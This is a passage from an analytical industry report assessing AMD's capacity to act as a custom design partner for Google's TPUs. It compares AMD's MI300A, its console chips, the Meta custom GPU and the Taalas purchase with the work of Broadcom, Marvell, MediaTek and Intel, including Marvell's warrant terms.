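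The EPYC processors in TPU 8tx provide much of the security, besides doing the usual work of a host. TechRadar explains that AMD's encryption technology protects data in the host's memory and checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, said customers need their data to "stay private, even from the underlying infrastructure" (Gibson, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, 2026).

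Axion could not easily have done this job, since Google's confidential computing runs only on x86. TechRadar reports that, according to AMD, Google's security experts have examined AMD's firmware in depth. Google also plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centers, where a model's owner may have to trust hardware that another company operates. This makes a well-tested security system especially valuable.

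TPU 8tx shows that Google will buy AMD's CPUs when they do something Axion can't. It also suggests a reason to put AMD's cores inside the TPU package, because a link there is harder for an intruder to tap than one across a circuit board. This is a more specific argument for AMD than reinforcement learning is. But it only holds if Google still lacks a suitable Axion when the tenth generation arrives, and Intel could also offer Google confidential computing.

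TPU 8tx uses standard Turin processors in their own sockets, from a family that AMD launched in October 2024. AMD could supply them without designing any part of a TPU or seeing the plans for the next one, so TPU 8tx is not evidence of a jointly designed chip. TechRadar cites a ServeTheHome report that Google chose Turin because it matches TPU 8t's existing PCIe interface, and that AMD's newer Venice processors would have added no bandwidth to the accelerator.

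TPU 8tx also shows an advantage of keeping the CPU separate. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's modular approach lets it deliver specialized systems "in a matter of months rather than years". Google could replace Axion with EPYC and keep its existing TPU silicon. If the Axion cores had been inside the TPU package, the same change would have required a new package and possibly a new chip design.

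## What AMD can offer as a custom chip designer

AMD has shipped most of the ingredients of a hybrid TPU, including server CPU cores, stacked dies and HBM shared by a CPU and an accelerator. It has also made custom chips for individual customers in volumes of tens of millions. But it has rarely started from another company's architecture, as it would have to with Google's TPU.

### Console chips since 2013

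AMD supplied the main processors for Sony's PlayStation 4 and Microsoft's Xbox One, which launched a week apart in November 2013. Each chip combined eight of AMD's small "Jaguar" CPU cores with a GPU from its Graphics Core Next family, but the customers decided the GPU's size and the memory design. Sony chose a larger GPU, with 18 compute units to Microsoft's 12, and 8 gigabytes of fast graphics memory. Microsoft used slower, cheaper memory and added 32 megabytes of memory on the chip to make up some of the difference.

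The customers also contributed circuits of their own. Microsoft's engineers designed the Xbox One's audio processor, and AMD built it into the chip. That processor was a small part of a chip that was otherwise mostly AMD's. Google would bring nearly all of a TPU's computing logic, so AMD would have to integrate far more of its customer's circuitry.

AMD sells the finished console chips to Sony and Microsoft. It has also licensed its designs, which is the smallest of the four partner roles. ATI, a graphics company that AMD bought in 2006, had licensed the Xbox 360's GPU design to Microsoft, which arranged the manufacturing itself. AMD licensed its Zen CPU design to a Chinese joint venture in 2016 and its graphics technology to Samsung in 2019, and both deals led to chips that reached the market.

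AMD has shown with its console chips that it can supply one customer in volume. Sony sold more than 117 million PlayStation 4s. AMD's *2025 Annual Report* lists the PlayStation 5, the Xbox Series X and S and Valve's handheld Steam Deck among its current products. It gives gaming revenue of $3.9 billion for 2025, up 51%, but that figure combines semi-custom chips and graphics cards.

AMD's console chips are weaker evidence that it could design TPUs. A console generation lasts about seven years, with perhaps one major revision in the middle, while Google has recently announced a new TPU every year. Console processors also have their memory on the circuit board, so AMD learned little from them about HBM or advanced packaging.

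### The MI300A and El Capitan

AMD's closest precedent for a hybrid TPU is the Instinct MI300A, which it launched in December 2023. The MI300A puts 24 CPU cores and a large GPU in one package, where they share 128 gigabytes of HBM.

The bottom layer of the package is an interposer, a slice of silicon that contains only wiring. Four I/O dies sit on it, with eight stacks of HBM around them. The I/O dies contain the memory controllers, a shared cache and the links to other chips. Three of the I/O dies each have two GPU dies on top, and the fourth has three CPU dies. Each CPU die has eight cores and is based on the one in AMD's fourth-generation EPYC server processors.

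AMD attaches the compute dies with SoIC, the TSMC stacking method that SemiAnalysis mentioned in its August note. SoIC bonds copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the other, where older methods use tiny balls of solder. By AMD's figures, this allows more than fifteen times as many connections in the same area. AMD first sold chips made this way in 2022, when it stacked extra cache memory on EPYC and Ryzen processors. It later stacked the compute dies themselves in the MI300A, which is harder because they use much more power and give off much more heat than cache.

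El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 43,000 MI300As. It ranked first in the Top500 in November 2024, at 1.742 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Each node has four MI300As and no separate host CPU, so the MI300As' own CPU cores run the operating system and the CPU part of each program. El Capitan is good evidence that AMD can make a hybrid chip in quantity and keep it working in a large machine, although tens of thousands of chips is a small order by Google's standards.

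AMD has changed the mix of dies in this package before. The MI300X, a standard GPU for AI, replaces the three CPU dies with two more GPU dies. Microsoft's Azure cloud has an exclusive EPYC processor with HBM, announced in November 2024. Trade reports identify it as an MI300 package with CPU dies in every position. If they are right, AMD has already adapted the MI300 design for a hyperscaler, though as a CPU rather than an AI accelerator.

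AMD's newest supercomputer chip, the MI430X, is a GPU and does not continue the hybrid approach. AMD says it is powering the next exascale-class machines in the United States and Europe. The ones it has announced, such as Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, pair it with separate EPYC processors. The buyers who know hybrid chips best have therefore gone back to separate CPUs for now, though they may have had reasons that don't apply to Google. Google would be asking AMD to revive a design rather than copy a current one.

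### Replacing AMD's GPU dies with Google's

TPU dies could replace the six GPU dies in an MI300A only if Google designed them for that purpose, because AMD designed all thirteen dies above and below the bonding surface to fit each other.

#### The connection between the dies

With SoIC, the copper pads on the upper die have to line up with those on the lower die to within a fraction of a pad's width. Power for the upper die comes up through the lower one. Google would therefore have to design its TPU die to fit AMD's I/O die, or AMD would have to design a new I/O die to fit the TPU die. The two teams would have to agree on the size of the dies, the position of every connection and the power supply before either could finish its layout.

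The alternative is to leave the TPU's dies and memory much as they are and place an AMD CPU die next to them. UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) is an open standard for such connections, and AMD and Google Cloud were both among the companies that founded its consortium in 2022. This design would use less of AMD's stacking experience, but the work would be much easier to divide between the two companies. Google could also offer the same TPU die without the CPU.

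#### Memory coherence

Coherence means that every processor sharing a memory reads the latest version of the data. When a CPU core scores an agent's attempt, the new score is at first only in the core's cache, a small fast memory of its own, and the HBM still holds the old one. If the TPU reads the HBM at that moment, it trains on the wrong score. The MI300A prevents this kind of error in hardware by tracking which caches hold a copy of each piece of data.

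In a TPU, by contrast, Google's compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions, plans most data movements in advance. The TPU's local memories mostly follow those instructions instead of caching data automatically. Google could therefore do without full coherence and have the CPU write its results to HBM at agreed points. That would save a lot of design work, but each of those points would add a delay. The total delay would be greatest when the two processors exchange data very often, which is also when a hybrid TPU is most useful. Google would have to decide early how much coherence it wanted, because AMD can't add it to a finished die.

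#### Software

ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs, would be useless on a TPU. The CPU cores would be easier to support because they would run ordinary Linux programs. Someone would still have to write the firmware that starts the package, the driver that lets the cores send work to the TPU, and the code that divides the HBM between the cores and the TPU. Google has always written its own TPU software and would probably do most of this work, but it would need detailed documentation and quick answers from AMD.

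#### Responsibility for faults

The MI300A contains thirteen AMD dies and eight stacks of HBM. If each of these 21 parts had an illustrative 1% chance of a defect that testing had missed, only about 81% of the finished packages would work (0.99 to the power of 21), even if assembly never failed. Bonded dies cannot be separated, so one bad CPU die would also ruin the TPU dies and memory around it. Makers of such packages therefore test dies thoroughly before assembly.

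AMD bears nearly all of this risk on the MI300A. In a shared package, AMD and Google would have to agree on who pays when an AMD die ruins a Google die and how to determine which company was at fault, which would require access to each other's test circuits. Once the chips are in a data center, a technician can replace a failed host CPU and keep the TPU if the two are separate, but a dead CPU die inside a shared package may take an expensive accelerator out of service.

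### What AMD gained from Xilinx, Pensando and ZT Systems

AMD bought Xilinx in February 2022 for about $49 billion in shares. Xilinx makes field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Its experience with fast SerDes and advanced packaging is useful for custom work. FPGAs are often used in network equipment, so Xilinx has long worked on SerDes, and its Versal Premium chips have links that run at 112 gigabits per second. Xilinx also pioneered advanced packaging, and in 2011 it shipped an FPGA made of four dies side by side on a silicon interposer, the technique that TSMC now uses for most large AI chips.

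Pensando, which AMD bought in May 2022 for about $1.9 billion, designs processors that handle network traffic, security and storage for cloud servers. Its technology is now part of Helios, AMD's rack of 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs and 18 EPYC CPUs. AMD says Pensando networking connects the GPUs to each other and the rack to the rest of the data center. AMD doesn't make every part of the network, however. HPE said in December 2025 that its Helios racks would link the GPUs through a switch it had developed with Broadcom.

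AMD also bought the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion, according to *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026). When it completed the purchase in March 2025, AMD announced that ZT's design teams would join its data center business (AMD, 2025). It has since sold ZT's manufacturing business. The acquisition helped AMD design Helios but would be of little use to Google, which designs its own TPU racks.

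Xilinx brought more that a TPU could use than the other two companies did, because it had SerDes, which every new TPU needs. Google doesn't need Pensando's network because it already has its own for linking TPUs.

### Where custom chips fit into AMD's business

AMD does custom work in several parts of the company. Console chips belong to its gaming business. The annual report also lists semi-custom work under embedded products, the chips that go into cars, factories and communications equipment, where customers join AMD in "multi-generational programs". The custom GPU for Meta, described below, counts as data center AI revenue. SemiAnalysis's note says AMD has a custom silicon team, but the company's reports don't give the size or revenue of such a team.

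The closest measure of AMD's custom chip work is its figure for embedded design wins. A design win is a customer's decision to use a chip in a future product, and AMD values each by the sales it expects. These wins totaled $17 billion in 2025 and more than $50 billion since AMD bought Xilinx. But these figures cover the whole embedded business, and most of the total may be for standard FPGAs and processors.

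At its analyst day in November 2025, AMD set growth targets for the next three to five years of more than 35% a year for the whole company and more than 80% a year for data center AI. The annual report's summary gives no target for custom chips. AMD also forecast a data center chip market of more than $1 trillion by 2030. In AMD's *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* discussion a few weeks later, its finance chief, Jean Hu, said custom chips made up 20–25% of that forecast. That would be at least $200 billion a year.

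AMD didn't seem to be preparing to compete for that money. Hu praised what Google had done with Broadcom but said that TPUs were still "very specific" in the work they could handle, while customers wanted flexibility. Ramsay said that programmable GPUs would make up the other 75–80% and that AMD would pursue those. He expected other companies to do very well in fully custom chips, but saw opportunities for AMD in semi-custom versions of its GPUs, citing the MI430X. To make it, AMD replaced the main compute chiplet in its MI450 design with one that has more of the high-precision arithmetic scientists need.

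The plans for custom chips that AMD described to investors gave no reason to expect a TPU, but they don't rule out a Google project. Companies rarely announce a change of strategy before they have a customer for it, and eight months passed between the conference and the SemiAnalysis note.

### The custom GPU for Meta

AMD made its first big semi-custom sale in AI in February 2026, when Meta agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over five years. (Buyers at this scale measure orders by the electricity the equipment will use.) In return, Meta also received a warrant for AMD shares. Only the first gigawatt, which is to use a custom GPU based on the MI450, is a firm commitment.

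On a call with analysts, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that AMD and Meta had designed the chip around Meta's largest future workloads. AMD chose and arranged its existing chiplets to suit those workloads, and adapted the circuit board and the system. Su called the chip AMD's first custom GPU of this kind and said she expected other high-volume customers to want something similar.

Hu added that the chip needed no additional tape-out. Every new die needs a tape-out, so Meta's GPU must consist of dies that AMD was going to make anyway. It must differ from the standard MI450 in how many of each die it contains, how AMD connects and configures them, and what surrounds them. Hu said the extra development cost was "quite minimal", and Su estimated that at least 95% of the software would carry over from the standard MI450.

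| | Instinct MI455X | Meta's MI450-based GPU | A TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the architecture | AMD | AMD | Google |
| What the customer influences | general feedback | choice and arrangement of chiplets, board and system | everything |
| New dies for this customer | none | none | most or all |
| Software | ROCm | at least 95% shared with the standard MI450 | Google's own |
| Who can buy it | anyone | Meta | Google decides |

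The Meta chip shows that a hyperscaler trusts AMD to tailor an AI chip to its needs and that AMD can do it quickly. It is weak evidence that AMD could design a TPU, because AMD did not turn new logic into a new die, which is the main part of a design partner's job. Su said AMD was "not doing full ASIC" for Meta, because that usually takes a lot more time.

The chip may not be in service yet. In February, AMD expected production shipments in the second half of 2026. By July, Meta was testing workloads on Helios racks, and in November Kovar reported that Su had said Meta was among the first customers to bring them online. But Su was discussing the standard MI455X and didn't say whether the custom version had shipped.

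### Taalas

AMD's most recent step toward specialized AI chips is its purchase of Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023. AMD (2026) announced the agreement on August 6, ten days before Tom's Hardware published the Google rumor. 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD completed the purchase on November 17. The price is about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions.

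Taalas makes chips for inference (running trained models) and specializes them much further than Google does. An ordinary accelerator keeps a model's weights in memory and fetches them again for each piece of output. Taalas builds the weights of one particular model into the chip's wiring, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. The chip can run only that model, but 권 reports that Taalas claims it does so thousands of times faster than a GPU. Taalas's first chip runs a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the company is preparing others for larger models.

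Such a chip becomes obsolete when its owner wants to change the model, so Taalas has to design new ones very quickly. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) says Taalas takes two months to get from a model to a chip design, and argues that AMD was buying this speed as much as the product. Taalas can work this fast because most of the chip stays the same from one model to the next. Far more changes in a new TPU, so AMD could not use the same shortcut for Google.

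Taalas's team may be more valuable to a TPU project than its technology. Its founders include Ljubisa Bajic, who previously founded the AI chip company Tenstorrent, and the team has designed an accelerator that isn't based on AMD's GPUs. But AMD says it plans to add Taalas's technology to its own range of accelerators and build systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. As of November 20, it was still unclear how AMD would fit the chip in with its other products, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026). The timing of the purchase is therefore poor evidence for the Google rumor.

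### What AMD has not shown

AMD is not known to have delivered an AI accelerator that a hyperscaler designed, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged in its August note. AMD could have done some of this work in secret, but finished accelerators would be hard to hide once a cloud company had installed thousands of them.

AMD owns most of the technology a partner needs, but using a technology in its own products doesn't mean AMD can supply it for another company's. The table shows the two separately.

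| What Google might need | Where AMD has shipped it | Has AMD supplied it for another company's architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | EPYC, MI300A | yes, under license |
| Stacked dies with HBM | MI300 series | no known case |
| SerDes | EPYC, Instinct, Xilinx FPGAs | no known case |
| Links between accelerators | Instinct GPUs, Helios | only by licensing its protocol to an industry group |
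| Physical design of a customer's logic | parts of console chips | only within chips based on AMD's designs |
| Supply in high volume | consoles, EPYC, Instinct | no known case for an AI accelerator |

A SerDes circuit that works in an EPYC processor won't necessarily work in a TPU, because its performance depends on the manufacturing process, the package and the wiring at the other end. AMD would have to adapt the circuit, make and measure test chips, and give Google accurate models to use in its simulations. Broadcom does this routinely for customers and has done it for several generations of TPU, while AMD does it for its own engineers, who can ask the SerDes team when something is missing from the documentation.

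AMD has a bigger gap in linking TPUs together. It has connected its own chiplets and processors with Infinity Fabric for five or six generations, according to Ramsay, and licensed the technology to the consortium behind UALink, an open standard for linking accelerators. But a Helios rack links 72 GPUs, while a TPU 8t superpod links 9,600 chips. The numbers aren't fully comparable, since Helios sends its traffic through switches and Google connects TPU 8t chips directly to their neighbors. Google has its own protocol and wouldn't want AMD's, so it would need a partner that could implement Google's links without errors at a scale AMD has never tried.

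How well AMD could provide design services depends mostly on its working habits and staffing. When one of its own chips runs late, AMD can drop a feature or delay the launch, but if Google changed its logic late in the design, AMD would have to find engineers to redo the layout and still meet Google's date. AMD has also promised new CPUs, GPUs, networking chips and racks every year through 2030, and the engineers best qualified to work on a TPU would be in demand for those products. It could hire more, but experienced physical designers are scarce, and a new team would take time to become reliable.

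AMD's position is much stronger in volume supply. It already buys wafers, HBM and advanced packaging for its own accelerators and is preparing for about 3 gigawatts of deployments in 2027. Ramsay also told the Barclays audience that AMD doesn't sell racks or servers and leaves those to its partners. Google builds its own, so it would want the same arrangement.

These strengths and gaps make a CPU chiplet a far more plausible job for AMD than a complete TPU. To deliver a complete TPU, AMD would have to do several things for the first time, on a yearly schedule and for a customer that already has experienced partners. With a CPU chiplet, AMD would do what it does best and leave the SerDes, the links between TPUs and most of the physical design to others. Google could also limit its risk by designing the package so that the TPU works without AMD's chiplet, and sell that version if the chiplet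 came late.

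## Broadcom, Marvell and the other companies competing for Google's chip work

Google can choose among several companies for the kinds of work AMD might do on a TPU. Broadcom and Marvell have signed contracts, Intel designs another type of data center chip with Google, and trade reports link MediaTek to at least two TPU generations. AMD would have to take work from one of these companies or find work that none of them does.

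### From one design partner to several

Broadcom was Google's only partner on the TPU for about a decade. In March 2025, The Information reported that Google planned to work with MediaTek as well, partly because MediaTek charged less per chip. On April 6, 2026, Broadcom announced a new long-term agreement with Google, and Intel announced an expanded partnership three days later. *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips*, an April 19 Reuters story reposted by Nenni, relayed a report that Google was also talking to Marvell about two new chips for running AI models more efficiently. Marvell signed its agreement on July 29, less than three weeks before Tom's Hardware published the AMD rumor.

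A credible alternative helps Google bargain over Broadcom's margin, and a second design protects Google if the first is late. Each partner also brings experienced engineers, whom Google could not hire quickly. Extra partners do less to relieve manufacturing shortages, because Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell and AMD all rely mainly on TSMC and the same few makers of HBM. A new partner may have its own wafers on order, but it can't add to the total supply.

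Much of what the press says about these partnerships has no public contract behind it.

| Company | Confirmed by a contract or by the companies | Known only from market reports |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | develops and supplies TPUs; supplies networking parts | its share of each TPU generation |
| Marvell | develops custom chips that work with TPUs | which chips it will make first |
| MediaTek | has a custom data center chip business | work on eighth- and ninth-generation TPUs |
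| Intel | designs infrastructure processors with Google | making a networking chip for TPUs |
| AMD | supplies the host CPUs for TPU 8tx | the tenth-generation project |

### Broadcom

In its April filing, Broadcom said it had agreed to develop and supply future generations of Google's custom TPUs, and separately to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) applied that date to both agreements. But the date appears at the end of the filing's description of the second agreement and may apply only to that one. If so, Broadcom hasn't disclosed when the TPU agreement ends.

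The companies did not disclose financial terms, and Broadcom did not mention exclusive rights or a minimum volume when describing the TPU agreement. Google was reportedly already working with MediaTek when it signed the agreement. The agreement therefore secures Broadcom a part in future TPUs, but the disclosed details give little indication of how large that part will be.

On an earnings call two months later, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, made remarks that the investment bank Macquarie took as an acknowledgment that the company was gradually losing some of its share of the TPU work as Google brought in other suppliers. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) reported Macquarie's reading, citing Investing.com; Tan's own wording may have been milder. By mid-July, Broadcom's shares had fallen about 20% from their record high, partly because of worry about MediaTek taking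 TPU work. Morgan Stanley thought the worry was overdone, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026).

Broadcom's sales show no damage so far. Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on August 2, up 221% from a year earlier, and forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter. The $16.7 billion exceeds AMD's total revenue for its own third quarter. Google's spending can't be determined from Broadcom's figure, because it includes networking chips and the company had six customers for its custom accelerators.

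#### Why Broadcom is hard to replace

Small differences in SerDes quality matter a great deal in a machine as large as a TPU superpod. Suppose each of the 9,600 chips in a superpod connects directly to six neighbors, for a total of 28,800 links. If each link has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, a link will fail about every five weeks. At ten times that failure rate, one will fail every three or four days. Google's software can work around a broken link, but each failure may interrupt a training run that occupies thousands of chips.

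Broadcom gets much of its SerDes experience from network switches, the chips that direct traffic between machines in a data center. Its Tomahawk 6 switch, which began shipping in June 2025, can have 512 SerDes running at 200 gigabits per second each. Many companies buy these switches, so Broadcom learns how its circuits behave in equipment unrelated to Google. The switches also give Broadcom additional leverage over Google, which would still have Broadcom's networking parts in its racks even if it moved all its TPU design work elsewhere.

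Experience producing TPUs in volume is harder for a rival to acquire. On the September earnings call, Broadcom said it had delivered Ironwood in high volume to both Google and Anthropic, and had begun production shipments of TPU 8i to Google. Statementdog's transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, also includes the claim that 8i performs at least about as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU. Broadcom routinely ships one generation while starting production of the next. AMD does this with its own GPUs but has never done it with a TPU.

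Broadcom could also easily afford to cut its own price if AMD tried to win work by charging less. Its research and development spending, excluding share-based pay, rose only 5% in a year when revenue rose 86%. The figures cover the whole company, including its software business, but they suggest that extra chip sales need little extra engineering.

### Marvell's agreement

Marvell, an American designer of networking and storage chips, disclosed its agreement with Google in a *Form 8-K* (2026) filed on August 19. According to the filing, the companies signed the commercial agreement on July 29, and Marvell issued Google a warrant on August 18. The agreement covers the chips, and the warrant gives Google a financial reason to buy them, though the press often treats the two as a single event.

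The agreement covers custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem", and the filing lists five kinds:

- AI inference accelerators
- storage controllers, which manage the drives that hold data and saved models
- network interface controllers, which connect a machine to the data center network
- memory interface controllers, which handle traffic between processors and memory
- near-memory compute, which processes data beside the memory so that less of it has to travel

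Only the first kind competes directly with the TPU for its main job. The others move or store data for TPUs, and Marvell already sells similar products. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google’s TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* argues that Google chose Marvell because it already had these capabilities, including SerDes, packaging and fast links between dies. Two of the categories resemble the chips in the April report, which Futurum describes as an inference TPU and a memory processor to work alongside existing TPUs.

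#### How the warrant works

A warrant gives Google the right, but not the obligation, to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each until August 18, 2033. Google can buy only shares that have vested, meaning that it has met the conditions for them.

Google's right to buy 1,360,867 of the shares vests in four installments during the first year, regardless of how much it buys from Marvell. The right to buy the other 57.6 million vests in 240 steps of about 240,000 shares, one for each $500 million of revenue that Marvell earns from qualifying sales to Google between August 1, 2026, and January 29, 2033. Google would have to make $120 billion of qualifying purchases for all 240 steps to vest.

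Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) defines those sales narrowly. A product counts if Marvell develops it for Google under a written agreement that lets Google decide whether Marvell may sell it to anyone else. Control over a single feature is not enough. Google therefore can't earn shares by buying Marvell's standard networking chips unless the companies agree in writing to include them.

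Google would have to pay about $12.18 billion to exercise the warrant in full, buying 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. Anhata Rooprai of Reuters reported that the warrant "would be worth" that amount if fully exercised, but Google's gain would depend on the shares' market price at the time. It would gain nothing by exercising the warrant if the shares traded at or below $206.58.

If every share had vested and Marvell's stock traded at $300, Google would pay $12.2 billion for shares worth $17.7 billion, a gain of about $5.5 billion, or $93.42 a share. If Google had bought only $30 billion of chips, a quarter of the maximum, its gain at the same share price would be about $1.5 billion.

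Google can collect this gain without spending $12.2 billion, because the warrant lets it take fewer shares and pay no cash. At an average price of $300, it would receive about 18.4 million shares, worth the same $5.5 billion. Marvell had 876.9 million shares in August, so paying cash for the full amount would give Google about 6.3% of the company after the new shares are counted, while the cashless method would give it about 2%. Rooprai's report that Google could become Marvell's fifth-largest investor assumes the larger stake.

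For Google, the warrant works like a rebate that grows with Marvell's share price. At $300 a share, Google gains about $22 million, or 4.5%, on each $500 million of purchases. Futurum calculates a gain of 1.1% at $230, roughly the price after the announcement, and 5.9% at the June high of $329.88. Accounting rules can treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so the warrant's definition of revenue adds back any amount Marvell deducts for the warrant's value.

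#### What the $120 billion means

The $120 billion is the maximum amount of Google's purchases that can count under the warrant. Marvell describes the purchases as "discretionary" in its filing, and Futurum notes that the filing contains no minimum order or exclusivity. To reach the maximum in six and a half years, Google would have to buy about $18.5 billion of custom chips a year. Marvell is targeting a little over $10 billion in custom chip revenue from all customers in fiscal 2029. TheStreet Pro's *Marvell Tie Up With Google Brings Big Potential* rightly calls it presumptuous to credit Marvell with the whole sum.

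Marvell says its custom chip business grew from almost nothing to about 25% of its data center revenue in a few years, and Futurum counts signed programs at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The warrant names one custom product, Kestrel. Google may not sell its first-year shares until it has approved the production version of Kestrel or until November 2027, whichever comes first, so the companies probably expect at least one chip to be ready by about November 2027.

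Marvell's shares rose more than 11% in premarket trading on news of the agreement, while shares of Broadcom, its larger rival, fell more than 2%.

### MediaTek

MediaTek, best known for smartphone processors, is probably a more direct rival to Broadcom than Marvell is, because trade reports say it works on the TPU itself. Mujtaba and Cbonds both credit MediaTek with the inference chips, and Cbonds names Broadcom as the main partner for training chips.

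Broadcom contradicted part of this account on its September call, when it said it was already shipping Google's inference chip, TPU 8i, ahead of MediaTek. A company's statement to investors about its own shipments is better evidence than a market report, so MediaTek can't be the only supplier of inference chips in this generation. There may be two designs. Saleem's *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO’s Trillion-Dollar Praise* mentions a TPU called v8e, which is neither of the names Google announced in April.

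If Google has ordered inference chips from both companies, it has them competing to supply the same kind of chip. The remark, which came from a competitor, is also the closest thing to official confirmation that MediaTek has any TPU work.

MediaTek told investors in October 2025, without naming the customer, that it expected about $1 billion of revenue from custom data center chips in 2026 and several billion in 2027. It also aimed to win 10–15% of the market within two years. It estimated that market at $50 billion, which implies sales of $5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. These forecasts are more than a year old, and the market has grown faster than most companies expected. Even $7.5 billion a year would be less than half of Broadcom's AI chip revenue in the quarter to August alone.

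MediaTek, unlike AMD, has also already joined its CPU die to another company's accelerator. For Nvidia's GB10, the chip in a small desktop AI computer that went on sale in October 2025, MediaTek designed a die with 20 Arm CPU cores, and Nvidia designed the GPU die beside it in the same package. The job that would suit AMD best on a hybrid TPU is similar, although a server needs faster cores and more of them.

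### Intel

Intel's custom work for Google has so far been on infrastructure processing units (IPUs) rather than AI chips. An IPU takes over networking, storage and security tasks from a server's main CPU, which frees the CPU to run customers' programs. Intel and Google designed their first one together, and Google put it into its C3 cloud machines in 2022. In April 2026, they announced that they would develop more custom IPUs and that Google would keep using Intel's Xeon server processors.

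Intel told investors in January 2026 that its custom chip business grew by more than 50% in 2025 and ended the year at an annual revenue rate of more than $1 billion. That is roughly $250 million a quarter, which makes the business tiny compared with Broadcom's.

Unlike the other companies here, Intel can also manufacture chips. Saleem describes a market report that Google had chosen Marvell to design a networking chip for TPUs and would have Intel make it on Intel's 18A process. If the report is correct, Google would depend less on both TSMC and Broadcom. Other trade reports have linked Intel's packaging technology to future TPUs, but neither Google nor Intel has confirmed an order.

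Intel's CPU business is the more immediate threat to AMD. Like AMD, Intel has x86 server cores and its own confidential computing technology. In September 2025, it agreed to build custom x86 processors for Nvidia's AI systems. Google could therefore ask Intel instead of AMD for an x86 die to put in a TPU package.

### Is Broadcom losing its place?

Tan's reported remarks, MediaTek's TPU work and the Marvell agreement all suggest that Broadcom is losing share of Google's chip work. Broadcom's revenue suggests that Google and its customers want enough chips for several suppliers to grow at once. Broadcom can lose share and still sell more chips. For example, if Google's TPU purchases tripled and Broadcom's share fell from 100% to 60%, Broadcom would sell 80% more TPUs.

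Morningstar, an investment research firm that recommends Broadcom's shares, takes the second view. Morningstar's *Broadcom*, written after the June results, says the firm had expected Google to add a second supplier and calls this natural in AI infrastructure. The firm expects Broadcom to keep most of the TPU volume for at least five years, and it expects custom chips to reach a quarter of all AI computing. In October, Morningstar's Bebel (2026) still argued in *Could MediaTek Threaten Broadcom’s Lead in AI Chips?* that Broadcom's advantages were intact.

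The contracts mostly support Morningstar's view. Broadcom's contract covers future TPUs, while four of the five categories in Marvell's cover chips that work alongside them. Cbonds expects the Marvell agreement to hurt MediaTek more than Broadcom. That is plausible for the fifth category, inference accelerators, though Broadcom ships 8i and so could also lose inference business.

Broadcom also has customers whose orders don't depend on how Google divides its own among suppliers. By June, it had agreed to supply another 5 gigawatts of TPU capacity to Anthropic from 2027, 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity to OpenAI in 2027, and 3 gigawatts to Meta by the end of 2028, according to Moomoo's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call*. In September, Broadcom set AI revenue targets of about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, up from about $58 billion in 2026, according to TheStreet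 Pro's *Broadcom Update Keeps Eyes on the Prize*. It expects Anthropic to become its largest buyer of custom accelerators in 2027. Broadcom's TPU business could therefore grow even if Google bought more of its own chips elsewhere.

Morningstar's argument is weaker on price. Google can use MediaTek to get better terms from Broadcom without moving any orders, so the effect would not show up in share of volume. Broadcom's gross margin, before certain accounting charges, fell from 78% to 75% over the year to August. Price pressure from Google could be part of the reason, but a more likely one is the shift in Broadcom's sales toward chips, which grew from 57% of revenue to 70%. Software usually has higher margins.

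Google's chip partners also depend on continued growth to avoid taking work from one another. Neither Broadcom nor Marvell has disclosed a minimum order from Google. If Google cut its AI spending, it could order less from whichever partner was the most expensive or least useful, and the newest partners would have the least work under way to protect them. Broadcom has lost its exclusive position, but there is no good evidence that Google plans to replace the company.

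### What remains open to AMD

No known contract prevents Google from giving AMD whichever part of a TPU it chooses, but some parts are much harder to win than others. For the main compute dies, AMD would compete with Broadcom, which has a long-term agreement, and MediaTek, which reportedly won its place partly on price. Broadcom and Marvell together cover networking, and Marvell's agreement also includes memory and storage controllers.

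AMD's most obvious opening is to supply a CPU die inside the package. Marvell's filing doesn't list one, although its list isn't exhaustive, and Broadcom doesn't sell server CPUs. AMD would still compete with Google's own Axion, Intel and MediaTek. Its best argument would be that it has both fast x86 server cores and experience in stacking dies. Intel can also offer both, using its own stacking technology, but it has less experience with the stacking technology of TSMC, which makes the current TPUs.

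A less obvious possibility is Frozen v2, a project The Information has reported and Futurum describes. Google would build the structure of its Gemini models into a chip but leave the weights changeable. Its engineers reportedly expect six to ten times as much output per unit of power as from the newest TPUs, with deployment in 2028 at lower volumes. Futurum considers Marvell a natural fit, but no one has named a partner. AMD has relevant experience through Taalas, which builds the weights into its chips as well. But nothing connects AMD to Frozen v2, and the August rumor was about a TPU.

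| Company | Licensing IP blocks | Supplying a chiplet | Physical design and packaging | Delivering finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | provides SerDes as part of the whole job | no separate chiplet known | main TPU partner | TPUs in high volume |
| MediaTek | has its own SerDes | CPU die for Nvidia's GB10 | reported for TPUs | reported for TPUs |
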